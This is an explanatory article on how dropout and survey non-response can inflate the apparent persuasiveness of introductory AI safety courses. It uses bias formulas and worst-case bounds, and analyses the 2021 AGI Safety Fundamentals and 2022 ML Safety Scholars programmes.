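# Dropout from introductory AI safety courses and its effect on measured beliefs

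## How dropout can distort what a course appears to do to beliefs

Introductory AI safety courses teach newcomers why some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence to pose catastrophic risks, and what people are trying to do about it. Nonprofits, student groups and volunteer networks run them, mostly online and usually for free. Many people who enrol never finish, and organisers mostly ask those who do whether their views have changed. How persuasive a course appears therefore depends partly on who finishes it.

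Introductory AI safety courses differ more in name than in format. In BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a free course on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), participants spend three hours a week reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with a facilitator and around eight peers. They can do the 25 hours part-time over five weeks or intensively in five days. AI Safety Collab, which handles applications and scheduling for local groups in Europe and beyond, ran an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in early 2026, in groups of five to ten. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a student reading group, lasts eight weeks and has no assigned work outside the meetings. The 2024 round of the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, run by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, was much longer, with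 nine weeks of readings and group sessions and four weeks on a personal project, at about five hours a week. Some programmes have no project, and BlueDot now offers project work as a separate 30-hour course. Organisers typically send a survey at the end, in which they may ask whether participants worry more about AI than they used to, or whether they now expect to work on the problem.

### What the hypothesis claims

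The worry about dropout combines three claims. The first is that people the arguments fail to persuade leave more often than people they do persuade. The second is that survey results therefore overstate conversion (the change in views or plans that organisers attribute to the course), because they come mainly from people who stayed. The third is that a community that recruits from finishers ends up with more uniform views than the intake, which is everyone admitted to one round, including people who never attend.

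Even if unpersuaded people leave more often, the survey result might still be nearly right if few people left or the organisers also surveyed leavers. Results could also overstate conversion with no dropout at all, if unpersuaded finishers don't fill in the survey. Nor does dropout necessarily make beliefs within the AI safety field more uniform, since somebody who quits in week three can still enter the field by another route, and a sceptic who finishes may go on arguing inside it for years.

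Any claim about "conversion" needs to specify whether it means greater concern about AI risk, a stronger intention to work on it, or an actual job in the field. A participant can leave a course more worried about AI risk but less inclined to make a career of working on it.

### Where people disappear

People's existing views affect whether they apply to a course. BlueDot Impact pitches *AGI Strategy* at people who have read some essays, doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan, and want to change that. An engineer who finds the whole subject silly is unlikely to apply. This is called entry selection, and it limits whom the results describe. Because it happens before the first session, no end-of-course survey can undo it.

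Organisers may turn an applicant down, or the applicant may lose interest before they reply. The organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a nine-week remote course on improving the long-term future, report 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over eleven rounds of various AI safety courses. So more than 40% of applicants took part, but these totals do not separate the people the organisers rejected from those who withdrew.

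An applicant who gets a place may still be a no-show, someone who never attends a session. No-shows have not been taught the course's arguments, so their absence can hardly be a reaction to them, though it may well reflect what they already believed. Organisers who leave no-shows out of the denominator report a higher completion rate, although the same number of people finish.

Participants can also drop out between the first session and the last, and each programme has its own rule for who counts as finishing. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, lists the common requirements for a certificate as attending at least 80% of sessions, taking an active part in discussions and submitting a project. The Center for AI Safety requires attendance in the taught phase and some output from the project. The choice of rule can change the completion rate a lot. In its review of the alignment course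 that began in June 2024, BlueDot Impact reported that 67% of participants attended session 8 and 50% submitted a project. AI Safety Collab advertises a 54% completion rate and an average satisfaction of 9.5 out of 10, but does not state how it defines completion or whose ratings it averaged.

Attrition, the loss of participants between admission and the end, can also cause more attrition. As attendance fell in the 2024 course, some discussion groups became so small that BlueDot disbanded them, which split people up or moved their weekly meeting to a new time. So one participant who left unimpressed could cause others to leave who had no objection to the material.

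People who finish a course may still not answer the survey, but this is the easiest loss of data to fix. The *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that the course's organisers made the stipend depend on completing the survey and got a response from every graduate, though they sent the survey only to graduates.

Moderate losses at each stage of a course can combine into a large one. Suppose 85% of the people admitted attend at least once, 65% of those finish, and 65% of the finishers answer the survey. The results then describe only about 36 of every 100 people admitted.

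### When missing people cause bias

Losing 64 people out of 100 sounds fatal for any conclusion. It need not be. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, a review of research on why people do not answer surveys, set out the relationship:

bias = share missing × (respondents' average − missing people's average)

Bias here means the average among people who answered minus the average over everybody. If a share *s* of people are missing, the respondents' average is *R* and the missing people's average is *M*, then the average over everybody is (1 − *s*)*R* + *sM*. Subtracting that from *R* gives a bias of *s*(*R* − *M*).

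In an invented example, a course takes in 100 people and its arguments make 40 of them more concerned about AI risk. Of those 40, 80% finish the course, as do half of the other 60, and every finisher answers the survey. The survey would then find that 32 of 62 respondents, or about 52%, had become more concerned, compared with 40% of everyone who started.

| | Entrants | Finish | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
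| Persuaded | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Not persuaded | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 38 |
| Share persuaded | 40% | 52% | 21% |

The organisers find that the course persuaded 52% of the people they surveyed, but the figure for the whole intake is 40%, even though everyone given the survey answered it honestly. The bias is the dropout rate multiplied by the difference in persuasion rates between completers and dropouts, which is 0.38 × (51.6% − 21.1%), or 11.6 percentage points.

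If persuaded and unpersuaded people leave at the same rate, dropout does not bias the result, because the bracket in the formula is zero. For example, if only 20% of each group finish, the survey goes to 8 persuaded people and 12 unpersuaded ones and gives the correct figure of 40%. The result is less precise, though, because with 20 finishers, chance alone can easily move the figure ten points up or down in any one round.

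In the example, only the ratio between the two finishing rates matters. Rates of 16% and 10% give the same 52% as rates of 80% and 50%, because in both cases a persuaded person is 1.6 times as likely to finish as an unpersuaded one. A low completion rate therefore makes a large bias possible but is not evidence of one.

Groves and Couper make the same point with spending on clothes. Respondents in their example spend an average of $201 a quarter. If 40% of the sample is missing and those people average $228, the estimate is $10.80 too low. If only 5% is missing but those people average $501, the estimate is $15 too low, a larger error even though one-eighth as many people are missing. The error is severe only when the missing share and the difference in spending are both large. If 40% is missing and those people average $501, the estimate is $120 (37%) too low.

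Groves and Couper describe a view of non-response in which each person has some probability of taking part, and that fits a course well. Half the unpersuaded people in the example finish, and the distortion comes entirely from a slight difference between their probability of finishing and that of the persuaded people.

This makes it hard to separate the reasons for leaving that distort measured beliefs from those that don't. Exams, new jobs, awkward time zones and the length of the course all look unrelated to belief. BlueDot, for example, suspected that an extra week helped lower attendance at session 8 from 71% in its previous round to 67%. But dropout among busy people is harmless only if those who find the arguments gripping quit as readily as those who find them weak. That seems doubtful, because someone who thinks the subject is very important will probably find the five hours.

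Dropout can also make a course look less persuasive than it is. Suppose people who are convinced early see no point in the remaining sessions, so that half of the persuaded finish and 80% of the unpersuaded do. A survey of those who finish then shows 29% persuaded, which is almost eleven points too low.

Since the formula applies to one question at a time, the same missing people can distort the answers about concern but not those about career plans, or the other way round. Dropout can also distort comparisons between rounds. If conversion is 30 points higher among finishers than among missing people in every round, losing 5% of the intake inflates measured conversion by 1.5 points, and losing half inflates it by 15. Organisers who compare two such rounds would credit the one that lost half its intake with 13.5 points of extra conversion that did not happen.

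### Worst-case bounds

Organisers can usually work out what share of people is missing, but not those people's average answer. The same problem prevents the calculation in *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of non-response to the 1980 General Social Survey, a large US opinion survey. Organisers also can't count on a higher response rate to reduce the bias proportionally, since a National Academies volume on survey nonresponse cites several studies as evidence against a linear relationship between the two.

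Organisers can report a range. The method goes back to the economist Charles Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, a 1989 working paper that became a journal article in 1990. The blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains the main step. The average over everybody is the average among people whose outcome the researcher can see, multiplied by their share of the group, plus the average among the rest, multiplied by theirs. The researcher can observe everything except the average among the rest. Manski substitutes the lowest possible value for it, then the highest, and the true average over everybody must lie between the two results.

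For a yes-or-no outcome, the range of possible results is easy to calculate. In the invented course, the organisers see 62 finishers, 32 of them persuaded. If none of the 38 leavers were persuaded, the figure for the whole intake would be 32%, and if all of them were, it would be 70%. That range includes both the true figure of 40% and the misleading 52% among finishers. If only half the finishers had answered, 16 persuaded and 15 not, the range would run from 16% to 85%. For yes-or-no outcomes, the width of the range always equals the share of the intake whose answers are missing, so admitting more people doesn't narrow it.

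These bounds are appealing because they require no assumptions about the people who left, but the ranges are unsatisfyingly wide. It is reasonable to believe that some leavers were persuaded and others were not, but ruling out the extremes on that basis adds an assumption about leavers.

The bounds could be on what leavers believe now or on what they would have believed had they stayed for the last four sessions. Manski's problem concerned outcomes that people would have had under a treatment they did not receive, whereas a leaver received part of the treatment. Emailing her might reveal her current beliefs but not what she would have believed had she stayed, because an argument that failed to persuade her in week two might have persuaded her in week five. The 100-person example avoids this difficulty only by treating each person's reaction as fixed from the start.

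Checking what leavers believe now may take little effort. Groves and Couper calculated how many nonrespondents a follow-up study would need to reach to detect the bias in each of their clothing cases. The number was 20,408 when the loss and the difference were both small, and seven when both were large. If a course has heavy dropout and the unpersuaded are much more likely to leave, a handful of calls would reveal the bias, provided the organisers pick leavers at random and the ones they pick respond.

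### Beliefs at entry and reactions to the course

Any estimate tighter than the worst-case range depends on an assumption about why people are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the reasons. Likelihood and Bayesian methods require that the data be "missing at random" and that the parameter governing who goes missing be distinct from the one under study. For inferences about sampling distributions, Rubin added the condition that the observed data be "observed at random". The three categories that textbooks now use come from this paper. Van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, calls data missing completely at random when "the probability of being missing is the same for all cases". Data are missing at random when that probability depends only on what the researcher has recorded. They are missing not at random when it depends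 on the unseen value itself, even among people with similar records.

"Missing at random" is a poor name, since the missingness it describes can be highly systematic, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that writers have used the term inconsistently. Suppose a course's application form asks how seriously applicants take AI risk, and half the intake is sceptical and half sympathetic. The course persuades 20% of the sceptics and 60% of the sympathetic people, or 40% overall. Sceptics finish at a rate of 40% and sympathetic people at 80%, whether or not the course persuades them. A survey of finishers would show 47% persuaded, but the organisers know the starting mix, so they can recover exactly 40% by giving the two groups equal weight.

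Such corrections don't work in the earlier example, where people left because of how they responded to the arguments and nobody recorded those responses. Two participants with identical application forms had different chances of finishing if the arguments persuaded only one of them. Weighting by the form would restore the right number of initial sceptics, but people who remained unpersuaded would still be underrepresented among them.

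Dropout can depend on what people believed when they arrived or on how they reacted to the course. Only the second involves persuasion during the course, but the first can look like persuasion. Suppose a course changes nobody's mind. Of its 100 entrants, 40 arrive concerned about AI and 60 do not, and 80% of the concerned group and 50% of the others finish. Concern was 40% among entrants, but it is 52% among finishers (32 of 62). Organisers who compared these percentages would wrongly conclude that the course had raised concern by 12 points. Comparing each finisher's answers before and after the course would reveal the error, because nobody's answer changed.

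The same caution applies to evidence that sceptics drop out more. People who arrive doubtful may be both less likely to finish and harder to persuade, and a raw comparison of leavers with finishers would mix the two effects. Showing that the arguments drove people away would require comparing people who started with the same views. Application forms record those views imperfectly, because applicants who want a seat have a reason to sound keen. Asking finishers at the end to recall their earlier views avoids that incentive but provides no information about the leavers' initial views.

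Organisers would get better data by asking the same question about AI risk after every session. Someone who left in week four would then have given three answers, and organisers could check whether people whose concern had stalled by week three were more likely to drop out than people whose concern was rising. Much of the reaction to the course that now goes unrecorded would be recorded, so weighting could account for it. The data would still miss a person's reaction to their last session if they skipped the form that evening, and that session may be the reason they quit.

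## The 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals programme

EA Cambridge ran AGI Safety Fundamentals online in the summer of 2021. It was a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, wrote the curriculum. The organisers published enough figures to follow the intake from application to survey. One of them later co-founded BlueDot Impact, which took over the course.

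The programme was a response to dropout from an AI safety reading group in Cambridge. Newcomers would turn up, fail to follow the discussion and not come back, so Ngo offered to put together a structured introduction. In early 2021 he and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, tested it with ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world, and that summer EA Cambridge ran it for a much larger intake.

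Newcomers to machine learning started with an introductory talk. For the next seven weeks, everyone read for about two hours a week and met weekly for 90 minutes in a discussion group of about five. Groups more interested in policy replaced the last three weeks with a short governance curriculum. Afterwards, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own. Five of the 28 facilitators led two groups.

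### From application to survey

The organisers expected about 50 applications. They give the number received as 268 in one place and 258 in another. By either count, they admitted a little under two thirds, choosing people who fitted the target audience until they ran out of facilitators.

| Stage | People | Share of intake |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 258 or 268 | – |
| Admitted | 168 | 100% |
| Attended at least 75% of discussions | about 120 | 71% |
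| Answered the end-of-programme survey | 83 | 49% |

The programme had no certificate to define completion, so the nearest measure is attending at least 75% of the sessions. Participants had to attend six of the seven, since five is only 71%. Someone who missed two sessions is therefore counted with those who never came. The organisers do not say how many of the other 48 people did not attend at all, left early or narrowly missed the mark.

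The figure of 120 is also uncertain, because the 2021 attendance records were probably incomplete. BlueDot Impact later admitted that the organisers of the 2022 round had "no idea" who attended each session, because facilitators mostly ignored the attendance form. The 2021 programme had a similar form, and its organisers afterwards planned automatic reminders for facilitators who didn't fill it in.

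By mid-November, more than two months after the last discussions, 83 people had answered the survey. The 85 who hadn't can't all have dropped out. If about 120 people attended regularly, at least 37 of them did not answer, and they make up at least 44% of the missing answers. The true share is higher if any of the 83 had poor attendance, but the organisers don't report how many did.

Dropout and survey non-response need different remedies. If all 83 respondents were regular attenders, getting responses from the other 37 regular attenders would have cut the missing share from 51% of the intake to 29% without reducing dropout. The remaining 48 people, who did not attend regularly, would have been harder to reach, and the selective attrition hypothesis is mostly about them.

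The people who answered the survey seem to have been the keener half. They reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on the programme, when the readings and discussion should have taken about three and a half. They also rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so at most about one in eight gave a score of five or lower. It seems more likely that many lukewarm people never opened the survey than that nearly everybody liked the programme, because 48 of the 168 missed at least two sessions.

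### Changes in concern about AI risk

The organisers asked respondents how their perception of the risk from future AI systems had changed during the programme. In their answers, 42% said they had become more concerned, 5% said they had become less concerned, 49% reported no change and 4% were unsure. If all 83 answered this question, about 35 people became more concerned and 4 became less concerned.

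People who had become more concerned said they now understood more ways things could go wrong, saw few concrete paths to safety, or hadn't realised how few people worked on the problem. The handful who had become less concerned generally felt they understood the subject better and had come to appreciate how much researchers disagree.

These percentages describe only the 83 people who answered. Worst-case bounds give the possible range for the whole intake by assuming first that all 85 missing answers went one way, then that they all went the other.

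| Answer | Among 83 respondents | Lowest possible, all 168 | Highest possible, all 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 42% | 21% | 71% |
| Unchanged | 49% | 24% | 75% |
| Less concerned | 5% | 2% | 53% |
| Unsure | 4% | 2% | 52% |

The finding that the programme raised concern about AI in more people than it lowered is fairly safe, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The data alone don't rule out the opposite, but the extremes in different rows can't all be true at once, because the same 85 non-respondents would have to give contradictory answers. For the number who became less concerned to match the number who became more concerned across the whole intake, the less concerned would have to outnumber the more concerned by 31 among the non-respondents. At least 36% of non-respondents would then have become less concerned, compared with 5% of respondents. This is hard to believe,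 even if disenchanted people left much more often than others.

In a middle case, the share who became more concerned would fall from 42% to about 30% of the whole intake. This assumes that all the respondents were regular attenders, that the 37 regulars who didn't respond reacted as the respondents did, and that none of the other 48 participants changed their minds. The published figures don't establish that this happened, and some of the 48 attended several discussions and may well have changed their minds. But the scenario shows that the figure could fall by twelve points without sceptics dropping out in large numbers, if the course had no effect on people who didn't attend regularly.

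The largest group of respondents, those who reported no change, is also the hardest to interpret, because it could include both people who arrived alarmed and stayed alarmed and people who arrived doubtful and stayed doubtful. The organisers did not publish respondents' starting levels of concern, so readers cannot tell how many of the 41 were sceptics who finished the course. If many were, unpersuaded people do stay, but if almost none were, such people either rarely enrolled or had left by the time of the survey.

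### Likelihood of a career in AI safety

On average, respondents put their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% before the programme and 68.0% after it. The organisers describe this rise of 10.5 percentage points as a 10% increase. The figures measure only intention to work on AI safety. As evidence of actual work, the organisers gave only examples of participants who had gone on to machine learning labs, won scholarships from large grantmakers or started building up the field themselves.

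Both numbers come from the same survey, which people filled in after the programme. The organisers chose this because they thought applicants might overstate their interest in an AI safety career to win a place, which would make a "before" figure from the application form too high and the apparent change too small.

The same 83 people also supplied both averages, so dropout between two surveys can't have produced the rise.

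The drawback is that participants had to recall their "before" views from memory. Someone who was at 60% in both July and October may remember starting at 50%, because the course felt important and they assume it changed something. An average error of ten points in that direction would produce nearly the entire reported rise. People can also make the opposite error, since those who have come round to a view often think they held it all along, which would make the survey understate the change. The two averages don't show which error was larger. The question about concern has a similar weakness, because it asked people to judge their own change directly.

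Participants surveyed at the end of the course still have an incentive to please the volunteers who ran it. They have just taken a free course and know the volunteers hope to bring people into the field, so they may want to say that it worked.

The application form would still have been useful even if every applicant had exaggerated by fifteen points. The average would have been useless as a baseline, but organisers could have compared the applicants who later stopped responding with those who answered, because both groups would have exaggerated equally.

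If the 85 people who did not respond did not change on average, the average rise over all 168 people is 10.5 × 83/168, or 5.2 points. The true figure could be lower. If those 85 people became about ten points less likely on average to pursue such a career, the average change over the whole intake would be zero. Strict worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful, because each of the 85 could have changed by up to 100 points either way, which puts the average change anywhere from −45 to +56.

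At least one respondent, after toying with the idea of AI safety work for five years, came away much more certain that it wasn't the right path, but still interested in following the field. The organisers wanted future rounds to make clearer that such a career would not suit everyone. Someone who decides against the career could reasonably skip both the project phase and the survey.

The spread of the answers also narrowed, from a standard deviation of 25.7 points for the remembered "before" to 22.3 for "after". Since both figures come from the same people, dropout can't explain the difference. Either the respondents' plans became a little more alike, or the respondents remembered their earlier plans as more varied than they were.

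Facilitators' estimates are a partial check, since facilitators also met people who later left. On average, they estimated that 1.5 members of their group were at least 80% likely to pursue an AI safety career, which is about 30% of a group of five. But only 15 of the 28 facilitators replied, and those whose groups had disbanded had less to report.

### Groups that dwindled to nothing

The organisers reported that a few discussion groups dwindled to nothing while others thrived. When a whole group disappears, scheduling or poor facilitation explains the loss at least as well as belief does. If "a few" means three groups of five, they would account for 15 of the 48 people who missed the attendance mark, or nearly a third.

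The online tool that the organisers used to find meeting times did not work properly for people in India, and it confused participants in other time zones about which day they were filling in. Some participants thought they were giving their availability for only the first week, but the organisers used it to set a meeting time for all seven. Rescheduling was difficult for groups whose members lived far apart. The organisers also thought they should have vetted and trained facilitators better and arranged substitutes for those who became too busy.

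These losses may still have biased the results. The organisers ranked participants by prior knowledge of AI safety, experience in machine learning and career stage, and grouped people with similar rankings. When a group collapsed because of a bad time slot, the programme therefore lost several people with similar backgrounds. If experienced engineers were harder to persuade than students, for instance, losing one group of engineers would raise the measured conversion rate, even though none of them had left because of the arguments.

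Attendance records by group could help show whether logistics or participants' beliefs caused most of the dropout. If logistics did, the dropouts should cluster in a few groups. If beliefs did, people should also have dropped out across the groups that thrived, and they should have been the more doubtful members. The organisers published no such breakdown. They emailed participants a drop-out form after the first week and later regretted not acting on it more, but they did not report the reasons people gave.

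### Counter-arguments and missing accounts

The organisers warned that not everyone had filled in the survey and that the results might not represent all participants. They attached this warning to the figures on how valuable people found the programme and on age, gender and ethnicity. It applies just as much to the figures on concern and career plans, where they did not repeat it.

They also left open whether there should be a separate programme that weighed the arguments for and against the importance of AI safety, "as opposed to just introducing the broad arguments in favour". This matters for interpreting the 42%, because someone who came to test the case for AI risk would have found a course that mostly took the case as its starting point, and might have left for that reason without having rejected any particular argument.

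Some participants in later rounds noticed the same gap. Clifford (2023), in *Thread*, invited people who had taken the course to share their reflections. One wished that it had included more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. Another had hoped for more discussion of whether AI poses an existential risk, found little, and said that the course "didn't change my mind much". That participant still thought the course well worth the time, so disappointment with the arguments doesn't always make people drop out.

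No one who dropped out of the 2021 round seems to have published an account of it. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describes joining as a participant in 2021, receiving offers of paid facilitator roles in 2022 and 2023, and writing up the curriculum for others. Most available testimony about the programme comes from people like Reynolds, who stayed involved and so were also easier for the survey to reach.

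The most detailed account by an unpersuaded participant comes from a data scientist in Finland who took the programme at around that time and did not drop out. She had asked for a group with at least one other person from industry but did not get one. She was quiet in the early meetings and spoke more as the weeks went on, but she came to realise that she was adapting herself to the group, using the right vocabulary and talking about AI safety as a shared project. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. At the end she still had no settled view on whether AI risk mattered. Her facilitator would have recorded good attendance and growing engagement, and might well have counted her among the persuaded.

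## ML Safety Scholars, 2022

The Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars once, online, in the summer of 2022. The programme taught machine learning (ML) and then ML safety research, mostly to undergraduates. Unlike the 2021 organisers, the Center got final survey responses from every graduate and published the reasons people left.

*Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for nine weeks of study at 30 to 40 hours a week, with $4,500 for students who completed the programme, or $4,000 without the final project. The programme lasted ten weeks: two on machine learning, three on deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI), three on safety and two on the project. Students wrote programs, summarised research papers and sat a final exam, and teaching assistants graded the assignments.

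Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, reports more than 450 applications and just over 100 admissions. Of those admitted, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out, a dropout rate of 39%, which he rounds to 40%.

Woodside's account of attrition includes students who gave up only the final project, which was not required for graduation. If he counted any of them as both graduates and dropouts, the intake was smaller than 104, but by no more than three people, because it exceeded 100.

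The completion rule matters more. Students originally had to pass every assignment, which usually meant scoring at least 70%. Woodside later let them miss two, because about six students probably wouldn't have graduated in time otherwise. Under the original rule, about 57 people would have graduated, or 55% of the intake instead of 61%, though nobody's beliefs would have been different.

### Reasons for leaving

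Woodside lists 56 reasons for the 41 dropouts, because some people had more than one. For each reason, he also gives the share of women and the share of men it applied to.

| Reason | Dropouts | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 | 20% | 9% |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 | 13% | 8% |
| Content harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 | 13% | 11% |
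| Had plagiarised | 8 | 17% | 5% |
| Never submitted the first assignment or got in touch | 4 | 3% | 4% |
| Work or school took up time | 3 | 3% | 3% |
| Confused by staff miscommunication | 2 | 3% | 1% |
| Unspecified | 6 | 7% | 5% |

The table does not list disagreement with the arguments about AI risk as a reason for dropping out. This would be good evidence against selective attrition if the organisers had asked about disagreement, but Woodside does not give the question they asked dropouts or say whether they offered a list of answers. Staff must have written at least some of the categories, since no student would give "never got in touch" as a reason. A student who said the case for AI risk seemed weak would not have fitted any category, and the closest would have been "wanted to spend time on other things".

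Any students who left because they disagreed, but didn't say so, are most likely to be in that category, since people tend to find time for what they think is important. But a student who took a better summer job would give the same answer whatever they thought of the arguments.

Going by the stated reasons, at most 22 people, or 21% of the intake, could have dropped out because of disagreement. They are the 12 who preferred to do other things, the six whose reasons were unspecified, and the four who never submitted an assignment. Those four may never have started the course, in which case it can't have put them off, although they may already have had doubts. The true figure would be higher if some people who cited illness, schoolwork or difficulty gave those reasons out of politeness. Some probably did, especially those who cited difficulty.

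The counts are a little unreliable. Every dropout has at least one reason, but the percentages add up to only 79% for women and 46% for men, so they must be shares of everyone admitted. If 13% of women and 11% of men found the content harder than expected, that is at least 11 people, but the list has eight. An intake of about 30 women and 74 men fits most of the rows, and would imply that roughly 12 people found the content harder than expected and ten wanted to do other things.

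Workload clearly explains a good deal of the dropout. The organisers had asked applicants to confirm that they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many students later told Woodside they had assumed this was an exaggeration. Dropouts who gave him feedback made much the same comments as everyone else, and many wished for less work, though he does not say how many replied. Hours alone can't explain who left, because only 47% of graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week on the programme, so many finished it in less time than applicants had been told to expect.

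The order of the curriculum is also evidence against disagreement as the main cause of dropout. The safety lectures began in week 6, so a student who left in week 2 had mostly studied perceptrons and regression. The early weeks did include some of the case for AI risk, because students discussed a conceptual reading every week, such as Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and could attend talks by safety researchers. Woodside does not say when people left. A count by week would help, since difficulty with calculus would be an unlikely explanation for a cluster of departures after week 6.

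The organisers also had a record of students' views during the course, because students had to write responses to the papers they read, including a strength and a weakness of each. Some of the later papers were about safety. Someone could rate the responses without knowing who later dropped out, then compare the ratings of dropouts and graduates from the same week. The test would be imperfect, because students who are short of time write thin responses whether or not they agree with the paper.

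### What the graduates reported

Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. The other 18 presumably reported no change. The conversion rate among graduates, in the sense of greater concern, is therefore 70%.

The only missing answers are those of the 41 dropouts, so the worst-case bounds are simple to work out over all 104 people.

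| AI safety now seems | Among 63 graduates | Lowest possible, all 104 | Highest possible, all 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More important | 70% | 42% | 82% |
| Neither | 29% | 17% | 57% |
| Less important | 2% | 1% | 40% |

Even if every dropout had come to think AI safety was less important, 42 people would have moved in that direction and 44 in the other. So if the graduates described their own change correctly, the programme raised more people's opinion of AI safety's importance than it lowered. The 2021 figures support the same conclusion only with an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

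The size of the effect is much less certain. The 70% would overstate the rate for the whole intake by about four points for every ten points by which the dropouts' conversion rate fell below the graduates'. If the 22 dropouts whose reasons for leaving don't rule out disagreement were unmoved, and the other 19 reacted as the graduates did, the rate for the whole intake would be 55%.

The true figure could well be lower, even if no dropout rejected the material. If most dropouts left during the first five weeks, they missed most of the safety material, and the natural guess is that their beliefs did not change. The true figure would then be close to the lower bound of 42%. This is a fair estimate of the programme's effect on the people it admitted, but a poor guide to how persuasive its safety material was to those who reached it.

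There is no baseline measurement of participants' beliefs. The *Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application* asked which books on AI safety applicants had read, whether they had completed a reading group, why they wanted to take part and whether they had been involved in effective altruism, but not how likely or serious they thought an AI catastrophe was. As in 2021, it is unknown how many of those who reported no change started as sceptics.

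Woodside reports that many graduates were trying to work in AI safety and felt more confident in that choice, but that the programme reduced some students' desire to do the research. He doesn't regard this as a failure, since many had enrolled to find out whether the work suited them. Only one graduate came to think the problem less important, so most of those who became less keen on the research still thought the problem at least as important as before.

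Woodside later thought the curriculum should have included more counterarguments, such as those of Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher. A doubtful student in 2022 would have had to think of most objections alone, and had few chances to discuss them. The programme had too few teaching assistants to lead small-group discussions, and some students ended up in breakout rooms where nobody had a camera on.

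### Women were likelier to drop out

Woodside's team also tested whether what they knew about students predicted who would drop out. They looked at whether a student had taken an online ML course, multivariable calculus or advanced mathematics, had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, was a woman, or came from the United States. They also included some factors from their application scoring, which they kept private so that future applicants couldn't game them.

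Only gender was significantly associated with dropout. The odds ratio for women was 5.5, with an 80% interval of 2.6 to 12. The odds of leaving are the number who leave divided by the number who stay, so this doesn't mean women were 5.5 times as likely to leave. For example, if a third of men had left, their odds would have been 0.5 and women's odds would have been 2.75, which is a dropout rate of 73%.

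The other published figures suggest a smaller gap. Women were 19% of the graduates, or 12 people. If the programme admitted about 30 women, around 60% of them left, compared with a third of men, for an odds ratio of about 3. The two estimates could differ because of adjustment for the other factors, or because staff misclassified some students when guessing the gender of those who had not reported it. The 80% interval is narrower than the usual 95% interval, which would run from about 1.7 to 18 and still exclude 1, the value at which women and men leave equally often.

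Among graduates, Woodside found no significant relationship between gender and thinking AI safety more important, or between gender and putting the probability of an AI existential catastrophe above 50%. Giving women more weight, to correct for their higher dropout rate, would therefore probably change the measured beliefs little. But with only 12 women in the sample, he could have detected only large differences, and the women who dropped out may have held different beliefs from those who graduated.

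Having completed a reading group made no significant difference to dropout, which is the result most relevant to the selective attrition hypothesis. If people sympathetic to the arguments were more likely to stay, one might expect those who had already completed a course on them to stay more often.

This is weak evidence for several reasons. People can complete a reading group, and so encounter the arguments, without being persuaded. The comparison also doesn't separate believers from sceptics, since 90% of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. Some of the people who hadn't completed a reading group had probably been convinced by a book.

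The sample is also small. Among graduates, 29% had completed such a group. If the same was true of the 104 people admitted, about 30 had. Their dropout rate would have had to be around 29%, compared with 44% for everyone else, for the difference to be significant even at the 80% level. A ten-point gap would matter for any estimate of conversion, but it would most likely have gone undetected.

### How the stipend affected the results

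The $4,500 payment comes to about $14 an hour over nine weeks at 35 hours a week. But the announcement promised the money on completion, so the incentive to stay grew as the programme went on. A student who reached the safety lectures in week 6 had about three weeks of compulsory work left. If the organisers had paid nothing until then, finishing was worth $4,000 for about 105 hours, or $38 an hour. A student who found the safety lectures unconvincing would still have had a good reason to keep attending them.

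The stipend should therefore have reduced selective attrition, at least in the weeks when the arguments were most prominent. Most graduates said they wouldn't have done the programme without it, and five said it was their main motivation. If some of these people were doubters who would have quit an unpaid course, the survey includes opinions that surveys of other courses miss.

Money also attracted people with no interest in the subject. At least two students seem to have enrolled intending to plagiarise every assignment, and Woodside's team expelled them. The team suspected 19 students of plagiarism in total, but only eight dropouts are listed as having plagiarised, so the other 11 presumably graduated. Woodside thinks students mostly cheated because they had fallen behind, not because they didn't care, but anyone who copied their safety assignments had less contact with the arguments than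 you would expect of a graduate.

The team sent graduates an anonymous survey and got a full response rate by paying the final stipend only to those who confirmed on a separate, named form that they had completed it. Anonymity made it safer to admit to being unimpressed, but students who had just earned several thousand dollars may still have felt some goodwill towards the people paying them.

This arrangement eliminated survey non-response among graduates, which had been a large part of the problem in 2021. But it gave dropouts no incentive to respond, because they had already forfeited the money. Woodside acknowledges that the sample is biased towards graduates.

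Introduction to ML Safety, the course that replaced the programme, covered only the safety material, at five hours a week for eight weeks. According to *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*, participants in the autumn 2022 round who were eligible to work in the United States would receive $1,000 on completion, and others could take part unpaid. Comparing the two groups would show how many people stayed for the money and whether the paid finishers were more sceptical than the unpaid ones, although differences in time zone and nationality would confound the comparison. The next round allowed a second comparison, because the organisers halved the stipend to $500 for the same hours, as *Skill up in ML for AI safety* explains. They do not appear to have published either analysis.

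### The follow-up that did not appear

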